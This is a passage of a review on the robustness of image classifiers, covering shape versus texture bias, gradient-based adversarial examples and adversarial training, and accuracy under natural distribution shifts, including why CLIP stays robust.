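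Separate scores for shape and texture also explain some odd results from the older test. On that test, adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to cause mistakes, appeared to make ResNet-50 strongly shape-based. The most extreme version raised its shape bias from 22% to 74%. On the new test, the same network was worse at recognising both shape and texture, with its shape score falling from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture score from 0.57 to 0.50. By contrast, training on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures raised the shape score to 0.73, so that method did improve the recognition of contours.

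Among convolutional networks, the shape score correlated closely with the receptive field, the area of the picture that can influence a single unit. The BagNet with 9-by-9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. ResNet-152, whose units can draw on the whole picture, scored 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture. The networks also differ in other ways, including depth, so the correlation does not prove that the receptive field is the cause.

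Transformers that first combine information from neighbouring patches did better on shape than the plain vision transformer. Swin-B scored 0.80 and CMT-B 0.89, compared with 0.72 for ViT-B. The older test had not shown this advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network needs good local information to assemble a good overall shape. They compare transformers only with one another, because the transformers were trained on more varied pictures than the convolutional networks.

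Their main argument for trusting the new test is that it detects increased shape preference more reliably than the older test and Burgert and colleagues' suppression test after training methods that ought to increase it. This argument relies on assuming in advance that each method increases shape preference. Agreement between human observers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any expectation about networks.

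### Two animals from the same pieces

Contours can still be local cues, so a network might recognise an elephant from the curve of its trunk regardless of where the trunk is attached. Doshi and colleagues tested sensitivity to arrangement directly with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produced both pictures together, adjusting the shared pieces at each step to suit both arrangements.

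The test contains 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, so random guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts. ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the pairs, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet solved 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with captions, solved 77.8%, although the two transformers had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet. The best networks came close to the human score.

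One possible shortcut is to recognise the animals from small details where two pieces meet. BagNets, which could use such details but not the overall arrangement, solved only one to four pairs. Doshi and colleagues also looked at how a successful transformer, DINOv2, combined its patches. Its performance collapsed when they limited attention in the middle layers to patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when they blocked those nearby connections and left the distant ones.

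Training on stylised pictures had little or no effect on the anagram score, although it raises shape bias and, in Kim and colleagues' test, the recognition of contours. It probably helps networks detect an object's edges but not relate its parts. However, the anagrams are all painted animals on grey backgrounds, and 72 pairs are too few to rank similar scores reliably.

### Large transformers, image generators and vision-language models

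Despite its faults, the original test allows a rough comparison across several generations of models. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 21% for ResNet-50 and 42% for a large vision transformer trained on about 21,000 ImageNet categories. A transformer with 22 billion weights reached 87% (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*), but it was trained on four billion images, so size alone may not explain the difference. Wording alone can also change the score. CLIP scored 80% when its category names were put in one sentence template and 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 templates.

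Image generators scored highest on shape bias. To use one as a classifier, Jaini and colleagues added noise to a picture and asked the generator to restore it several times, with a different category in the prompt each time. They took the category that gave the closest restoration as the answer. Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% and Imagen 99%, compared with 96% for people. Parti, which generates images by predicting a sequence of image pieces, scored 92%.

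Blur may account for much of these scores. Noise destroys fine detail first, and Imagen also worked from pictures only 64 pixels wide. When Jaini and colleagues added similar noise to ResNet-50's pictures during both training and testing, its shape bias rose to 78%, but its accuracy on a set of unusual images fell from 56% to 43%. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that blurring an ordinary classifier's inputs reproduces part of the generators' advantage. They also trained one network design with different mixtures of two goals, classifying pictures and modelling what pictures look like. A mixture produced the most human-like shape bias, rather than modelling alone.

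A generator with a high shape bias can still rely on the background. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) changed the backgrounds of photographs from 20 categories and found that a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 lost far more accuracy than a version of CLIP with the same text component.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, rely on shape more than the older classifiers do but less than people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%, with an average of 61.6%. The score counts only answers that name one of the two cues, which the models did for 78.9% of the images on average. Asking for shape or texture in the prompt moved the score only within a range of 49% to 72%. The models included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision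 1.0, which their developers have long since replaced.

The closest evidence for newer models comes from a related test. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. Asking Gemma-4-12B for the coarse picture raised its share only to 56.5%, although prompts could make it follow written words in an image 98.7% of the time. Coarse detail is not the same as shape, since a sharp outline also contains fine detail, but current models evidently still weigh visual cues differently from people.

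### Which claims survive

Later experiments have greatly weakened the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. The original measurements accurately recorded how networks classified the test images, but texture took up extra space in those images, and the score could not distinguish a preference for texture from a weakness at recognising shape. Ordinary networks recognise shape about as well as texture when each appears alone, and their accuracy on everyday photographs falls more when parts are scrambled than when surfaces are smoothed.

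Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Under either definition, the network is using a small region of the picture, and the claim that older convolutional networks depend on such regions still stands. ResNet-50, for example, tolerates having large pieces of an image shuffled but solves only a sixth of the anagrams. The claim does not extend to every large network, since those trained with captions or without labels often do much better.

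This also changes the proposed explanation of fragility. Across the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, accuracy on noisy pictures correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62). But the networks with high anagram scores often had more training data too, so better use of arrangement may accompany robustness without causing it.

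## Searches for the smallest change that causes an error

Shape and texture tests alter a cue chosen in advance. A search for adversarial examples instead uses the network's gradient to find the pixel changes that would increase its error the most. Such searches have found changes too small for people to notice that cause networks with excellent test scores to fail.

### Following the gradient to a wrong answer

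The search uses the same gradient calculation as training, but it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of one picture to raise the loss.

The search also needs a limit on the change, since otherwise it could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and a common ℓ∞ limit for small colour pictures is 8/255, about 3% of that range.

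The one-step method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, moves every pixel value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y the correct answer, L the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the repeated version, called projected gradient descent. It takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

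δₜ = clip(δₜ₋₁ + α × sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ₋₁, y)))

The total change δ starts as random noise within the limit ε, and the clip function trims any pixel's change that exceeds ε. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.

In a linear classifier, tiny changes to many values can add up to an error. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high contains 3,072 values. Suppose a cat detector multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If a picture of a cat scores 0.5, changing one value by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.000314. But the search changes all 3,072 values by that amount in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by 0.96, to −0.46. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.02. A picture 224 pixels wide and high has 49 times as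 many values, so with weights of the same size the harmful shift would be 49 times as large, without changing any pixel more than before.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that real networks fail because they behave almost linearly over short distances. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation breaks down, and less linear networks have not proved more robust.

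### The first finding, and transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce it. They minimised c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), where x is the original picture, r is the change, l is the wrong answer, L is the network's loss and c is the weight on the size of the change. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, with several kinds of network. AlexNet classified a series of photographs correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

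Random noise did far less harm than the changes found by search. On handwritten digits, searched-for changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left 51% of the answers correct, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Ordinary dust, blur or camera noise may therefore never trigger the weakness that the search exposes. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the inputs found by search were extremely improbable yet lay close to virtually every test picture, but said they did not know how often such inputs occur. Their frequency in use depends largely on whether anyone is looking for them.

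An attacker may not need access to the network under attack. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. Changes made for a network trained on the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The smallest changes transferred weakly, but a quirk of one training run could not explain the transfer.

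### Training a network on pictures with wrong labels

If one change can fool networks trained on different pictures, the cause may lie partly in what those pictures have in common. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50, then picked a target category for each training picture and ran a 100-step search for a small change that would make the network choose that category. They limited the change to an ℓ2 size of 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of that size would alter each pixel value by a little over 2 of its 255 brightness steps.

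They relabeled each altered picture with its target category, trained a new network on these pictures, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other they always used the next category on the list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". They repeated the experiment on ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs.

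| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next category as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most informative, because a network that learned from what people can see in those pictures would call a real cat a deer and get every test picture wrong. The 43.7% in that row must therefore come from something in the small changes. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that photographs contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the category of new pictures, and that a small change can reverse these patterns. They call the patterns "non-robust features", though they are cues in the sense used so far.

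A pattern can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose one cue averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each identifies the animal correctly 84% of the time. If an attacker can shift either cue by 0.2 toward the wrong animal, the first cue's accuracy drops to 79% and the second's to 16%. Ordinary training does not favor the first cue, because it rewards a cue only for predicting the label.

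This account also explains transfer, because separately trained networks would tend to learn the same fragile cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on the version with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from it were also most easily fooled by changes made for the original ResNet-50.

### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered pictures also contained faint traces of robust cues. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust cues. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real pictures, so robust cues may explain part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-target set, it scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the concern and replied that they had designed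 the fixed-target set partly to rule out such leakage.

A second objection questioned whether all adversarial examples work this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the target network at least 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network at most 1.7% of the time. When he repeated the wrong-label experiment with them, the new network scored under 3% on real pictures because it had learned to give the visible objects the wrong names.

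Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data that contained no fragile cues. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand pixel changes of 0.9, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed nearly all its answers after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to show only that fixing such faults would not be enough, not that predictive cues explain every adversarial example.

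Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the fragile cues are. They built one training set from robust cues and another from fragile ones, trained networks on each using several methods, and reported accuracy as a percentage of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the fragile set gave 64.5% with labelled training but 14.1% with a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures. The robust set gave 88.0% and 86.1%. Fragile cues seem to help mainly the kind of training used to select them. They still predicted the categories of new photographs, so the original finding stands, but they are less useful across training methods than robust cues such as a tail or a pair of ears.

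Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, may also be a cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units, which forces the features to overlap. An attacker can nudge many features that each overlap slightly with a target feature, and the errors add up as they do in the linear cat detector. The networks generally became more vulnerable as they represented more features, and training them to resist attack reduced superposition.

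Gorton and Lewis also looked for signs of the same mechanism in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite a network's activity as a few active features). In the last stage of the network, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average, while attacked pictures activated 351. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of robust versions of the network more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so how much it contributes to the errors is unknown.

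### Training against the search

The main defence, adversarial training, puts the search inside the training loop. Its goal is

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

where θ stands for the weights, f for the network and E for the average over training examples. The inner part looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Since a search of a few steps finds only an approximate maximum, training gives no guarantee against a better search.

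The two imaginary cues show why this lowers accuracy. The most accurate combination weights each cue by its average divided by the square of its spread, which gives weights of 1 and 10. It is right 92% of the time, but only 44% if an attacker can move both cues by 0.2. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two bell-shaped groups like these, robust training acts as though every cue varied more than it does. One moderate setting of their formula gives weights of about 0.54 and 0.17. Accuracy is then 85% without an attack and 78% with one.

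Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same tradeoff. For the last row of the table, they rebuilt every training picture to match only the robust network's internal activations, then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way.

| Training method | No attack | Attack with ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Attack with ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
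| Ordinary, on rebuilt pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The third network became partly robust without being attacked during training, which supports the view that the data contribute to the weakness. When Li and colleagues trained such networks with other methods and tested them with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, they found much less robustness.

Disagreements like this are common, because a defence may make one search fail without making the network more robust. According to the public leaderboard RobustBench, more than 3,000 papers address adversarial robustness, and it is often unclear which approaches work. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which combines four different searches, as a common standard.

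### How much robustness more computation can buy

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% in 2024, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their network scored 93.68% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary networks scored close to 100%. It was trained on 500 million examples, most of them generated by another model. A ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as usual. Full ImageNet is harder still, and Ilyas and colleagues used only nine broad categories because of the difficulty and the compute required.

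Debenedetti and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and found that more computation improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their own scaling laws and projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The projection assumes the training methods of the time and extrapolates far beyond the training runs it was based on, which covered one family of convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights.

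The test itself may be partly responsible for the ceiling. Three members of the research team examined the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network, and on average they did 25% worse on these than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified all the other test pictures correctly, their overall score would be about 90%, close to the projected ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the search had blurred the object beyond recognition or produced what looked like a different one. Without those pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three team members are a small sample, but their errors suggest that changes within the 8/255 limit do not always preserve the right answer.

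Newer designs still have this weakness. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list adversarial changes among the hazards for large pretrained vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Language models also remain vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite researchers who question whether making these models robust is practical.

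### Gradients that people can read

Adversarial training also affects interpretability. The gradient with respect to the pixels has one entry per pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

The two-cue example suggests why. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. Ordinary training gives weights of 1 and 10, which point 79 degrees away from the line joining the average cat to the average dog. Robust training gives weights of 0.54 and 0.17, which are only 12 degrees off that line. Following the robust gradient would therefore turn a typical cat into something like a typical dog, while following the ordinary one would mostly change the faint second cue. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped groups,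 but no such proof covers deep networks.

Gradients are not the only evidence from real networks. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a robust network's activations matched those for a photograph, the result resembled the photograph, which did not happen with an ordinary network. Results from style transfer are also suggestive. Engstrom and colleagues report that it fails with an ordinary ResNet but works with a robust one, even when the style measurement uses only the last layer. VGG and AlexNet, which work well for style transfer without robust training, turned out to have early layers almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet.

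A readable gradient shows which small changes to one picture would affect the answer, but not how the layers combine what they detect. It also does not mean that the network recognises images as people do, since strong adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse at recognising both cues in Kim and colleagues' test. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as an ordinary network's answers depend on cues that people cannot perceive, a method that makes the gradient recognisable hides part of what the network is using.

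## Comparisons of many models on shifted test sets

An adversarial search finds failures that might never occur by chance. Researchers test how networks cope with more ordinary changes by building a second test set, with the same categories as the first but different pictures, and running many models on both. A model's accuracy on the original set often predicts its accuracy on the shifted one almost exactly, and few methods have raised the shifted accuracy above that prediction. CLIP, which was trained by matching pictures with captions, was the first clear exception.

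### Four ways to change the pictures

The simplest way to make a shifted test set is to damage existing pictures. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied the 15 kinds of damage that Geirhos and colleagues used to test networks trained on stylised pictures, each at five levels of severity. They scored each kind of damage relative to AlexNet:

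corruption error = sum of the network's five error rates ÷ sum of AlexNet's five error rates

ResNet-50's average corruption error of 76.7% overstates its gain in robustness, because the network also makes fewer mistakes on undamaged pictures, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. For one type of noise, its corruption error was 80%, so if AlexNet gets 89% of those noisy pictures wrong, ResNet-50 gets 71% wrong. The noise would then add about 46 points to AlexNet's error and 47 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared these increases and found that robustness had barely changed between the two networks, and had perhaps declined.

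Repeating a test set's original collection procedure changes the data as little as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathering 10,000 new pictures now called ImageNetV2. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check them. Networks lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point of the drop.

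The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that a decade of tuning against the same test pictures had inflated the original scores, since the newest models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the networks regained almost all of their original accuracy.

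Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop in accuracy to a bias in how the new pictures were matched to the old. The match relied on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its category. Each share was estimated from only a few votes, so some pictures got in because their estimates were too high by chance. After they measured again and corrected for the bias, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

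For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random, so a chair might lie on its side or appear from above. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared categories, accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 points. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that the networks, which name a single object, had been given whole cluttered scenes, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of finding the object. A substantial drop remained even after he allowed for problems with the labels.

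The fourth kind of shift changes how the object is rendered. ImageNet's collectors had told workers to accept only photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary pictures in these categories and 63.9% of the renditions. A related set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains only black-and-white drawings.

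### The line, and how to measure robustness against it

When Recht and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on the new pictures against its accuracy on the old ones, the points fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

This formula predicts 57.5% on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 70% on ImageNet, and 68.6% for one that scores 80%. A network can therefore improve on ImageNetV2 just by getting better at ImageNet.

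To separate the two kinds of improvement, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

Three imaginary networks show how it works.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy | Effective robustness |
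|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 64% | 64.2% | −0.2 points |
| B | 83% | 72% | 71.9% | +0.1 points |
| C | 76% | 70% | 64.2% | +5.8 points |

B has the highest score on the shifted test, but only C does much better than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

A method with high effective robustness may still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. One of their tests scores a network by its worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring video frames. On one set of videos, adversarially trained networks did better than expected for their accuracy on the unshifted test, with an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. However, the ResNet-50s among them did worse than ResNet-50s trained without the method, with a relative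 robustness of −8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some method meant to increase robustness. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. Extra data evidently helps only if it has the right content. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's pictures had −0.2.

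The linear relationship also appeared on data unlike ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on small photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and computer-generated objects. They plotted accuracy on probit axes, which spread out scores near 0% and 100%, because a gain from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors, while a gain from 50% to 51% removes only 2%. R², which equals 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.997 for a new version of the CIFAR-10 test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

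When accuracy on a shifted test set was plotted against accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, convolutional networks, transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours all fell on the same line. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved it along the line but not off it.

### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues found that the pattern clearly fails on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that networks classify as tumour or no tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals was therefore almost no help in choosing a model for the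 new one. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the spread, though strong data augmentation reduced it.

Other exceptions are milder. Adding one common type of noise to CIFAR-10 pictures produced an irregular pattern. On pictures from wildlife cameras at new sites, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.88), while networks trained from scratch followed a different line much less closely (R² = 0.54). The way a test set's pictures were chosen can also bend the line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to zero, and accuracy climbs steeply for stronger ones.

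The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make the models that do better on the ordinary test do worse on the shifted one. A network can fit a wrong label only by using some accidental detail of the example. Relying on such details may reduce accuracy only slightly on similar data, but much more where the details change. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers.

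A network's internal activity may be a better guide to how well it generalizes than its ordinary accuracy. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) treated the activations for all pictures of one category as a cloud of points and measured, among other things, how many dimensions the cloud effectively fills. Networks with nearly identical ordinary accuracy could differ widely in how well their representations worked for categories they had never seen, and those whose clouds filled fewer dimensions did worse. The measure also worked on 20 published network designs, each available in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. The older version transferred better when its clouds filled more dimensions than the newer version's. However, recognizing new categories is a different challenge from recognizing new pictures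 of old categories, so the measure may not predict scores on a set like ObjectNet.

### Whether artificial damage predicts natural failure

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, and their main evidence was ImageNet-R. In the table, AugMix randomly combines simple alterations of the training pictures, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network while scrambling its weights and signals.

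| Network | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| Stylised training pictures | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training produced the smallest gap only because it tripled the error on ordinary pictures. DeepAugment with AugMix is more convincing because it cut error on the renditions by more than ten percentage points while barely raising it elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurred photographs and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur.

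The disagreement is mostly about which shifts to count. Paintings and embroidery differ from photographs mainly in texture and fine detail, which these augmentations also change. The same techniques did little for a network trained to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. Its error roughly doubled on photographs from France, where the buildings look different, whichever augmentation was used. Training on artificial changes seems to help with similar natural shifts, and the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues used included no artistic renditions.

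### Why CLIP stood above the line

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). CLIP's losses on ObjectNet and on drawings are also much smaller than usual. Several years of changes to training methods had produced no comparable gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

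A comparison of finished models cannot explain the gain, because CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in at least five ways. It was trained on 400 million images, the images came from a different source, captions replaced category labels, its loss rewarded matching each image with its own caption, and at test time it chose between sentences such as "a photo of a dog". All the comparisons of published models described here have the same problem, because models that share one property usually share several. A plot can show which models remain accurate under a shift, but identifying the property responsible requires an experiment in which only one property changes.

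In one of several experiments, Fang and colleagues isolated the effect of the captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and their text by CLIP's method, and another, with the same image component, on the pictures and ordinary labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line, well below the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

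They then tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-style pictures and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on 14.8 million Flickr pictures without their captions, using SimCLR, which learns without labels by comparing altered copies of a picture. To teach it the ImageNet categories, they searched the captions for category names and used the 1.7 million pictures whose captions matched exactly one. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

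The evidence also weighed against the remaining explanations. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which is evidence against the number of images as the cause. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's had little effective robustness. Changing the test sentences sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

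Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images, and that captions help because they make diverse collections easy to assemble. They have good evidence that captions don't directly cause the robustness, although the networks in their experiments were far less accurate than the original CLIP. What makes one collection better than another is less clear, because "more diverse" could mean more varied styles, settings or viewpoints, or simply a closer resemblance to the tests. The advantage also shrinks steadily as developers fine-tune a model on a narrower dataset.

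### Whether CLIP had already seen the test

Drawings are a shift for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training pictures come from. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for test pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had near-duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

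These overlaps also complicate the measurement of effective robustness. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's test pictures, and LAION contains near-duplicates of only 0.14%. The ordinary test therefore resembles the training data of ImageNet models more than CLIP's, while the shifted tests resemble CLIP's more. Both differences raise CLIP above a line fitted to ImageNet models' results.

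Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing the familiar pictures from LAION and retraining CLIP. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. This left LAION no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. Accuracy fell on some test sets, but CLIP's overall performance remained high, so near-copies cannot be the main explanation.

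The experiment removed only images that were closer to a test drawing than ImageNet's best match. A sketch of a different lighthouse could therefore stay, and CLIP could still have learned from it what drawings look like. The experiment also used a CLIP model to measure similarity, and that measure may have left some useful pictures in place.

Another approach is to test models on changes that are rare even on the web. Much of the damage in ImageNet-C, such as blur and heavy compression, is common in web pictures, and recent models score near the maximum on several of the older test sets. *LAION-C* (2025) replaces that damage with six artificial distortions designed to be unfamiliar to web-trained models. Students took the same test in a laboratory, and the best models matched or outperformed the best students. When ImageNet-C appeared, models normally did worse than people on distorted images.

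### Language models and unfamiliar users

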